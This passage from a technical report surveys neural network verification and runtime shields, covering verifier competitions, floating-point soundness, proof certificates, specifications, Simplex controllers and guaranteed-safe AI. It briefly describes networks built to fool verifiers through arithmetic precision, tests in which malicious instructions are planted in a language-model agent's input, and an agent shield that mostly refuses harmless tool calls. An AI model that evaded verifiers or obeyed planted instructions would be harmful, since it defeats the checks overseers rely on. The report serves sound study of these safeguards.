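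Larger networks do need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided a network's weights among several graphics processors, as developers do when they train large models. In wide networks, this lowered memory use before the calculation by 80 to 90%, but peak memory use by only 34 to 39%. During branch and bound, the slopes that α-CROWN stores for each neuron used the most memory, so dividing the weights more finely will not solve the memory problem.

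### Why large language models remain out of reach

Language models use attention, which is harder to bound than ReLU. An attention layer multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another to set how much weight each token gets, then multiplies those weights by further numbers computed from the tokens. Both factors of each product depend on the input. If both equal some x between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic ignores that the factors are equal and allows anything from −1 to 1. Splitting also helps less than it does for a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear after one split, because a product stays curved on even the smallest piece.

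The competition's vision transformers show the progress verifiers have made with attention. A vision transformer is an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model. The two networks in the ViT benchmark have two and three layers, three attention heads per layer and about 70,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed them, made them this small because verification is difficult. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales numbers by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses constants after training. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Zhou and colleagues calculate that tightening every neuron's bounds individually in a transformer with 76,000 parameters would require solving 152,000 optimisation problems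 for a single branch-and-bound case. The smallest model in the LEANGUARD tests of tool-calling agents has 0.8 billion parameters, over 10,000 times as many as that transformer.

The networks in these benchmarks run once per question, while a language model runs once per token, and each token it picks becomes part of its next input. If a verifier considers a set of prompts, they may lead to different first tokens, each with its own continuation. If just two tokens were possible at each step, a 200-token answer would have 2^200 versions. Most applications also pick tokens partly at random, so a property of the answer becomes a statement about probabilities.

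Better algorithms could ease both of these problems, but they would not supply the set X of allowed inputs. For an image, "every picture within ε of this one" is a precise set, and when ε is small everybody agrees that the pictures in it show the same thing. For text, the natural choice would be "every message that means the same as this one", but nobody has formally defined that set.

For the safeNLP benchmark, for example, researchers instead built the set X from altered versions of a sentence. The original sentences came from two collections, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. The researchers altered each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turned each version into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 dimensions. X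 is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the versions of a sentence. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the same label everywhere in the box.

Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but its connection to language is loose, because the box may leave out paraphrases that the rewriting missed and may contain sentences with a different meaning. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is by far the larger network. The benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters that screen the inputs of larger systems, which would make them part of an overlay. A team that did so could claim that the filter's label is constant on certain boxes of embeddings, but not that the filter catches every way of asking a forbidden question.

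Work on larger language models is at an early stage. PyRAT can analyse transformers, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step "towards" a method for large GPT models. The competition has no established benchmark for text generation, so a vendor who claims to have formally verified a chatbot's answers is claiming much more than these tools have demonstrated. A buyer could ask which network, which set of inputs and which property the proof covers.

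### What random sampling can certify

Randomised smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. Instead of using a classifier f directly, it adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, and a theorem limits how easily its answer can change. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f gives the winning answer with probability at least p on noisy copies, with p above one half, then the smoothed answer is the same for every input within the distance

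R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. But its guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a team that deploys f without the noise gets no benefit from it. The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because p is estimated from a finite sample. Each answer may require thousands of runs of the network. Distance here is Euclidean distance between lists of numbers, so the problem of defining "the same meaning" for text remains.

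The verifier NNV offers another statistical method, conformal prediction, for networks too large for its exact analysis. The method measures errors on sample inputs and derives a margin that errors on new inputs from the same source will rarely exceed. This guarantee is also only probabilistic.

### Networks that control a physical system

All the proofs so far concern a single run of a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for such closed-loop systems, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. Given the network, equations for the physical system and a set of initial states, the tools compute, for each later moment, a set that contains every state the system could reach.

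In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons runs a car's adaptive cruise control. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool must prove that the distance between the cars stays above a safe minimum for the next 5 seconds. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the proof must follow about 50 decisions. Loose bounds after one decision enlarge the set of starting states for the next. This helps explain why the controllers are small and the initial ranges narrow. For example, the speed of the car behind starts between 30 and 30.2.

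Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, addresses whether an aircraft that follows a network's advice avoids a collision, a question the Reluplex experiments left open. It uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, that issue advice on climbing and descending once per second. The property to prove is that the aircraft never come both within 100 feet vertically and within 500 feet horizontally of each other.

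This kind of claim is stronger than one about a network's output, and it needs more assumptions. In VerticalCAS, the other aircraft flies on a constant horizontal course and the pilot responds to the advice in one of a few prescribed ways. The tool can add assumptions too. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax, one of the four tools, treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system from the benchmark's.

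## Checking what a verdict of "verified" covers

Like immrax's proofs, many verification results apply to something slightly different from the system people use. An assessor can check whether the company runs the network that the tool analysed, whether the verifier is correct, whether the specification expresses what people want, and whether anyone has changed the weights since the analysis.

### Is the proved network the deployed one?

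Researchers sometimes verify a substitute for the original model. The competition's YOLO benchmark is named after a well-known family of object detectors, but its designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. For a benchmark from database software, researchers trained one network to replace a tree of several networks, because verifiers struggle with the step that chooses between them. Kaulen and colleagues report both changes, but a claim to have "verified YOLO" that didn't mention the replacement would mislead a buyer.

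Even when the weights are identical, the function a proof covers usually differs from the one the product computes. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In single precision (32 bits), 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. In double precision (64 bits), it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both. A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once, so the same weights can give different outputs on two machines.

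Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how far an attacker could exploit this. They made versions of a digit classifier whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at once.

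They then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, four of them based on CROWN. In the precision test and the hardest of three ordering tests, all ten wrongly declared at least some images robust. All ten passed the easiest ordering test. Four passed the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the bad behaviour in the hardest ordering test, so the danger there was theoretical.

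Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with, although only near their decision boundaries. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) kept the weights of trained classifiers unchanged and looked for images that were only just robust according to the verifier MIPVerify. They found slightly altered versions that real implementations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, misclassified, even though MIPVerify's results had ruled out any such images within the permitted distance.

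A proof about exact arithmetic can also cover the deployed program if the proven margin is larger than the effect of rounding. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most 0.001. If the correct label leads by at least 0.01 in exact arithmetic, it still leads in the deployed program, because rounding can shrink the lead by at most 0.002. Bounding the rounding error is hard because the bound must hold for every order of operations the hardware might use. A team can instead fix the order, precision and rounding, and make the verifier follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues expect bound propagation to be valid under those conditions but don't offer a tool that does this. A vendor's claim of "floating-point soundness" may mean only that the verifier's own rounding never invalidates its bounds on the network in exact arithmetic.

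### Is the verifier right?

The VNN-COMP organisers count each tool's incorrect results, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample. In 2025, they counted these results under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if the network's output violated the specification when the organisers ran the network on it. The tolerant rule also accepted counterexamples whose outputs came within 10⁻⁶ of violating the specification.

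| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, tolerant | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

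The tolerant rule added 433 errors in 2025, all of which had counted as correct proofs under the strict rule, according to the published totals. Some of those proofs may well be right. If a verifier proves that an output stays above 0, the tolerant rule would treat an input that gives 0.0000005 as a counterexample, even though that output satisfies the specification. Kaulen and colleagues tried the tolerance because they had found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine but not on another. In 2026, the organisers set a reference environment and let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it broke the specification with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the reference software rounds.

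Agate's 2026 count of incorrect results is weak evidence about false proofs, because its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result among thousands of solved instances, which is a good record, and Vibecheck had none. But these counts can miss false proofs, since a false proof usually earns points if no tool finds a counterexample.

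Benchmarks with known answers help with this problem. Edoardo Manino generated the competition's 3-SAT networks from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so he knew the right verdict for each in advance. *SoundnessBench* uses networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else, which hides the faults from a gradient search. Any tool that declares a property true despite one of these hidden counterexamples has a bug. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The vision-transformer benchmark leaves out images with easily found counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, so a clean record there is weak evidence that a tool's proofs are right.

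A proof certificate lets an outsider check a verdict of "holds" without trusting the verifier. The verifier writes out its tree of cases, with a reason why each case contains no counterexample, and a much simpler program called a proof checker checks them. In the earlier proof that |x| stays below 1.5, for example, the case where neuron A is on gives y = x and x ≤ 1, so a counterexample with y ≥ 1.5 would require 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The checker repeats this arithmetic for each case and confirms that the cases cover every input, but it doesn't have to search for a proof.

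It is far easier to verify a checker than a verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes direct verification of a mature neural network verifier as close to infeasible, and reports the first certified proof checker in the field. However, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while researchers wrote a separate one in Imandra, a language that also supports proofs about programs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found bugs in three checkers for other kinds of solver.

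Proof certificates grow with the number of case splits, which makes them hard to store and slow to check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces memory use and checking time by removing steps that are unnecessary for the final contradiction.

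Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, count only a handful of tools that offer certificates, most in their own formats. Their verifier, PICID, writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent checker accepts them in the vast majority of cases. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

Without a certificate, an assessor can run a second verifier, preferably one that shares little code with the first. Agreement between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, would be weaker evidence because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. A certificate does not settle the question about rounding, because verifiers still assume an ideal mathematical implementation of the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* points out.

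### Does the specification say what people wanted?

A proof of local robustness covers only a small region around one input. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with a digit classifier and 100 test images. If a tool proves robustness around all 100, the proofs cover only images that are within ε of one of those test images at every pixel. A newly written 7 will almost certainly differ from each test image by more than ε in at least one pixel, so the proofs don't cover it.

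The proofs can support a statistical claim if the images are a random sample of those the deployed system will receive. With robustness proved around all 100 images in such a sample, we can be 95% confident that the network is robust around at least 97% of the images it will receive. This inference fails if the designers chose the images for their difficulty, as they did for several of the competition's benchmarks.

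Robustness is also different from correctness. Many definitions require only that a network give a slightly altered image the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong. Under these definitions, a network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign can be provably robust on that image, and a network that gives every image the same label is robust on all of them.

The opposite problem arises when a formal violation is not an actual error. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. In one, a handwritten 0 also looked like a 6, and the network changed its answer from 0 to 6. A domain expert might accept either answer, but the specification counts the change as a failure.

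The paper estimated how often this happens by having other classifiers vote on which labels were reasonable and accepting any label with about 30% support. By this test, 6.9% of the counterexamples for one digit network and 1.95% for one CIFAR-10 network were not real errors. Checking the same two sets by hand gave 79 of 695 (about 11%) for the digits and 35 of 615 (about 6%) for CIFAR-10. (The paper prints 12.86% for the digits, which doesn't match its own counts.) Since the hand-checked figures were higher, the votes were only a rough substitute for an expert. Most of the counterexamples were still real errors, so these results are a reason to check each counterexample, not to dismiss them all.

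A specification can also be too weak. In the YOLO benchmark, the property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after the image changes. The network could report several objects that aren't there and still satisfy the property. Ruling out false alarms would take an additional requirement.

When a system has only a few physical inputs, a team can often specify all the conditions it cares about. The competition's cersyve benchmark does this for nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. The verifier must prove that a safety condition holds throughout a bounded set of states, not just near some examples.

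A team can also make mistakes when writing the specification for the tool. Until 2026, the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what each tool accepted. The new version has a formal grammar, but no grammar can catch a wrong range. If someone enters contradictory limits, such as x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1, the set X is empty and every property holds. An assessor can detect this by asking for one allowed input, or by checking whether the verifier "proves" an obviously false property.

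### Do the weights still match?

A proof applies to one set of weights unless it was built to cover a range. For example, suppose a network computes y = wx for x between 0 and 1, and y must be at most 1. This property holds when w = 0.9. If fine-tuning (further training on new data) moves w to 1.05, the input x = 1 becomes a counterexample. If it moves w only to 0.95, the property still holds, but the proof for w = 0.9 would not show it.

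*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes how to include such a range. The verifier replaces each weight with an interval and proves the property for every network whose weights lie in those intervals. In the example, a proof for w between 0.8 and 1 would cover the move to 0.95. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, so the proof is more likely to fail. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the verifier can reuse the ranges it computed for the earlier layers and recompute only the last layer's.

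When a new proof is necessary, the old one can speed it up. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the old tree of case splits, dropping or changing splits that helped little. The verifier still has to prove each case with the new weights, but it spends less time finding useful splits. The method requires the updated network to have the same architecture. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes a similar approach with a Reluplex-style solver, and warns that after a large change many old results no longer carry over and the search may even take longer.

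Quantisation also changes the weights, rounding them to a small set of values, often the 256 that fit in 8 bits, to save memory and time. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart, rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by at most 0.005, so a proof that holds for all weights within 0.005 of their original values would cover the change. But many quantised networks also round the numbers passed between layers, which such a proof would not cover. It is usually better to verify the network after quantising it. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks because integer arithmetic avoids floating-point error.

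A team can store a cryptographic hash of the weights file with the proof and compare it with the deployed file's hash at each release, to check that the proof was done on the same weights. A matching hash doesn't show that the hardware does the additions in the same order. Customers who use a model only through a vendor's interface can't make this comparison, so they depend on the vendor to tell them when the model changes.

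## Building a shield that blocks unsafe actions

A shield is a component between a network and the outside world that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Engineers compute it from a specification and a model of the environment. As with the refund check, the guarantee does not depend on the network's weights, so nobody has to analyse the network.

### Stopping before a wall

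A car is d cells from a wall and has speed v. At each step, its controller changes v by −1, 0 or +1, though never below 0, and the car then moves v cells. If d falls below 0, the car has crashed. Suppose that d = 5 and v = 3:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | One-step check | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 | allows | allows |
| Hold speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | allows | blocks |
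| Accelerate | 4 | 1 | 6 | allows | blocks |

A check that covers only crashes on the next move allows all three actions. But holding speed leaves the car 2 cells from the wall at speed 3. Even if it then brakes at every step, it moves 2 cells, then 1, and hits the wall.

A car that brakes at every step from speed v moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. No other sequence of actions stops it sooner. The car can therefore avoid a crash exactly when

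d ≥ v(v − 1)/2,

and the states that satisfy this inequality form the safe set. The shield allows an action only if the car will still be in the safe set afterwards.

If the car starts in the safe set, the inequality is an inductive invariant of the shielded car. The shield always has an action to allow, because a moving car can brake and a stationary car can stay where it is. Braking from speed v uses v − 1 cells and leaves at least v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, which is the stopping distance at speed v − 1. So even a badly trained network cannot crash the car, provided the car moves as described. According to *Science of Safe AI*, designers of control systems have long defined safety as staying inside a safe set.

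### Finding the safe set by solving a game

Most systems have no simple formula for the safe set, but a program can find it by elimination. The program starts with every state in which nothing bad has happened yet, removes any state from which every action leads outside the set, and repeats until nothing changes. For the car, the first round removes the state d = 0, v = 2, because even braking moves the car 1 cell. The second round removes d = 2, v = 3, because braking from there leads to the state just removed.

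The car always responds in the same way, but many environments are less predictable. The calculation then becomes a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) used such games to compute shields for hardware. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

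One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve, and it should learn to keep the water hot with as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

The first step is to write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", here one second later. The limits on the water level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for a valve that has just closed is

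G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

or in words: whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

The second step is to describe the environment. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or not. This description, called an abstraction, must include everything the real tank can do, but it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. Here it omits the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover.

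The program then combines the requirements and the abstraction into a game, which has 602 states in this example. The environment can pick any water level the abstraction permits, the controller picks a valve setting, and the controller loses if a requirement fails. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions certain to keep the system in this set.

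The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation no matter what the controller did.

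### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it acts before the choice, it gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step, and the learner picks one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. The learner must be able to accept a changing list of options.

In the second arrangement, the learner can choose any action, and the shield replaces that action only if it is unsafe. This also works with a network that has finished training, and the network needs no information about the shield. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

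When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer can either penalize the learner for its choice or give it the reward for the replacement. If the learner gets the replacement's reward, it may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield replaces them with good ones. A penalty discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that they stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

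### The experiments of 2015 and 2017

Bloem and colleagues began with a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. Their shield enforced three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. This shield must produce an output at every step, whereas the monitors in Schneider's classical result halt a program.

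The tool computed the shield in a fraction of a second, and the circuit needed only 41 logic gates and 5 memory elements. The researchers attached it to a controller in which they had planted two bugs. One occasionally switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and the other left the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approached. In the published run, the shield corrected each fault by turning both lights red for that step.

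A second test used rules for a component that controls access to a shared data connection on a chip. Building a shield took between 0.1 and 242 seconds for six of the nine sets of rules and exceeded the one-hour limit for the other three, although those three had only 12 to 23 states. The method is slow because, after each correction, the shield must keep track of every controller output that could have been the intended one. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of states in the rules.

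Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five learning tasks:

| Task | Safety requirement | Time to compute the shield | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
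| Submarine game Seaquest | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | not reported | no violations, same score |
| Water tank | the requirements above | under 1 s | faster learning |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The experiments show that the method works when the model and the observations are right, but they did not test what happens when either is wrong. The grid worlds had exact models. In Seaquest, the network's only input was the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen and diver count directly from the simulator.

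### Accepting a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In an environment with some randomness, this may rule out most actions. A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small risk of violation. Its model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. Let p(a) be the probability of a violation after action a if every later choice is as safe as possible, and let p* be the lowest such probability among the available actions. The shield allows a if

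δ · p(a) ≤ p*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0.5 the shield allows up to twice the minimum risk, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The researchers estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. These are the results over 300 training games:

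| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, including the largest, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. A shield with a limited horizon looks further ahead than the one-step check on the car, but it can still miss dangers beyond that horizon.

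*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that these shields also do not guarantee that the total risk stays below a set limit. In one example, an agent passes through three stages. It can take or avoid a 10% risk in each of the first two, but it cannot avoid a 10% risk in the third. Taking the first risk raises the lowest achievable total from 10% to 19%, which a shield with δ = 0.5 allows. The shield also allows the second risk, because the comparison at that stage is the same. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%. To allow either risk but keep the total below 20%, a shield has to remember whether the agent took the first one.

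Heck and colleagues also prove that no probabilistic shield can have both of the classical shield's advantages, which are guaranteeing safety and never interfering with a safe agent. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B. In each room it can choose between a harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the bad action in only one room meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both always causes a violation. When an agent in A tries to take the bad action, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in B. To guarantee the limit, the shield must therefore restrict the bad action in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would choose it only in that room and so already met the limit.

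Their preferred solution keeps the guarantee but gives the agent less freedom. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, a program checks the actions that the agent proposed and adds one to the allowed list only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The shield is safe at every stage and gradually permits more, though it may need long records of past runs. It must update only between runs. If it updated during a run, it could approve the bad action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 100%.

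### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture is an older approach to the same problem. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to twenty years earlier. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simpler certified backup controller, and a certified decision module that switches control to the backup when danger approaches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

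For the car, the backup could be "brake at every step". The decision module would check whether the car could still stop after the advanced controller's next action, and switch to the backup if it could not. This is the same condition as the shield's, because no backup can stop the car in a shorter distance than constant braking. A gentler backup that brakes only on every other step, starting with the first, needs v(v − 1) cells to stop the car, twice as many, so the switch has to happen earlier. A shield allows any action after which some strategy can keep the system safe, while Simplex allows an action only if its chosen backup can do so. Simplex can therefore be more restrictive, but engineers only have to analyse that backup instead of solving a game over all strategies.

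In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when doing so is safe and retrains the network in the meantime. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and relies on checks during operation. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their design prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes give unsafe commands.

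Simplex is still a standard recommendation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases runtime protection on it, combined with shielding or switching, where complete verification is infeasible.

### Wrong models and misread states

Suppose the car's brakes take effect one step late. By the shield's formula, a car at d = 3 and v = 3 has just enough room to stop, but this one moves 3 cells, then 2, and crashes. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the brakes work immediately. Shields like those of Alshiekh and colleagues carry no guarantee once the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The researchers call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

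Designers can make the model more cautious. A shield that assumes late brakes, with a stopping distance of v(v + 1)/2, is safe for both cars but restricts the faster-braking one more than necessary. Designers can also estimate the model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the shield as the agent explores and the estimates improve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for error in the estimated model and proves, under stated assumptions, that the agent is safe in the real environment with high confidence. At the start, the agent must explore to collect the data that the shield needs, and Brorholt and colleagues list balancing exploration and safety among the challenges.

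A shield with a correct model can still allow an unsafe action if it receives the wrong state. If the car is 5 cells from the wall at speed 3 but the sensor reads 6, the shield calculates that holding speed will leave 3 cells, just enough to avoid a crash, and allows it. The car actually ends up with 2 cells and cannot avoid crashing. If the sensor's error is never more than one cell, the shield can allow only actions that are safe at every distance consistent with the reading. It would then block holding speed at a reading of 6, even when the true distance is 6 and the action is harmless.

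Delays cause similar errors, because an old reading describes where the car used to be. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends classical shields to delayed observations and tests shields in driving simulators. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) treats noisy sensor readings as probabilities and makes unsafe actions less likely, which is a weaker guarantee than ruling them out.

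### Too many states to solve

A car with 100 possible distances and 10 possible speeds has 1,000 states, but ten such cars have 10^30 combinations. Jansen and colleagues reduced their Pac-Man model from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by leaving out which dots the player had already eaten. This does not reduce safety, because the dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately. Looking only ten steps ahead further reduced the computation, but the guarantee does not extend beyond those steps.

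Other researchers avoid solving a full model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a function to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. They report considerably safer training on navigation tasks, and performance similar to that of a shield that checks single steps. *ProSh* (2025) offers formal guarantees without a model, but the guarantees depend on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. Such methods handle larger problems but lose part of the appeal of shields, because safety again depends on something the system has learned.

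### Shields for language-model agents

Several recent projects use the word "shield" for software that checks a language model's tool calls. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), ShieldAgent derives logical rules from policy documents and evaluates them on the agent's history, partly by using a language model. The paper's own system, FORGE, decides deterministically and can track dependencies between agents.

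In practice, a shield can block too much. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a shield with and without malicious instructions planted in the agent's input. The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with the planted instructions and 4.6 without them, so most refusals interrupted harmless work. These averages are rough because each condition had only 12 episodes. In a larger experiment that replaced the language model with a deterministic planner, the shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

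*MENTOR* (2026) compares shields for agents by criteria such as whether their decisions are deterministic and whether they can enforce the order of actions, but not by whether they compute a safe set. Many tool calls don't require computing one. If refusing a call changes nothing, and nothing else can cause a violation, then every state that satisfies the rule is in the safe set, so a one-step check allows exactly what a shield would. The refund limit works this way, and hand-written rules are enough to enforce it.

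Looking ahead matters when doing nothing can also break the rule. Suppose an agent may take a server offline for at most ten minutes, an update takes eight, and restarting takes three. A one-step check would allow the update, because the server will have been offline for only eight minutes when the update finishes. But restarting brings the total to eleven minutes, and blocking further calls at that point would just leave the server offline. A shield would block the update from the start, but only if its model included the restart time.

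## Assembling a guaranteed-safe case: world model, specification and verifier

A shield's guarantee fails when the environment does something the shield's model excludes. Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of research proposals, faces the same problem on a larger scale. These proposals also rely on a specification and a model of the environment, but they aim to cover powerful, general AI systems and environments as complicated as a power grid or the climate.

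Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the family and defined it. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. Their framework has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
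- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that outsiders can audit.

The world model makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes instead of outputs. Without one, the shop in the refund example can prove that no excessive refund passes its overlay, but it can't prove that no customer is overpaid.

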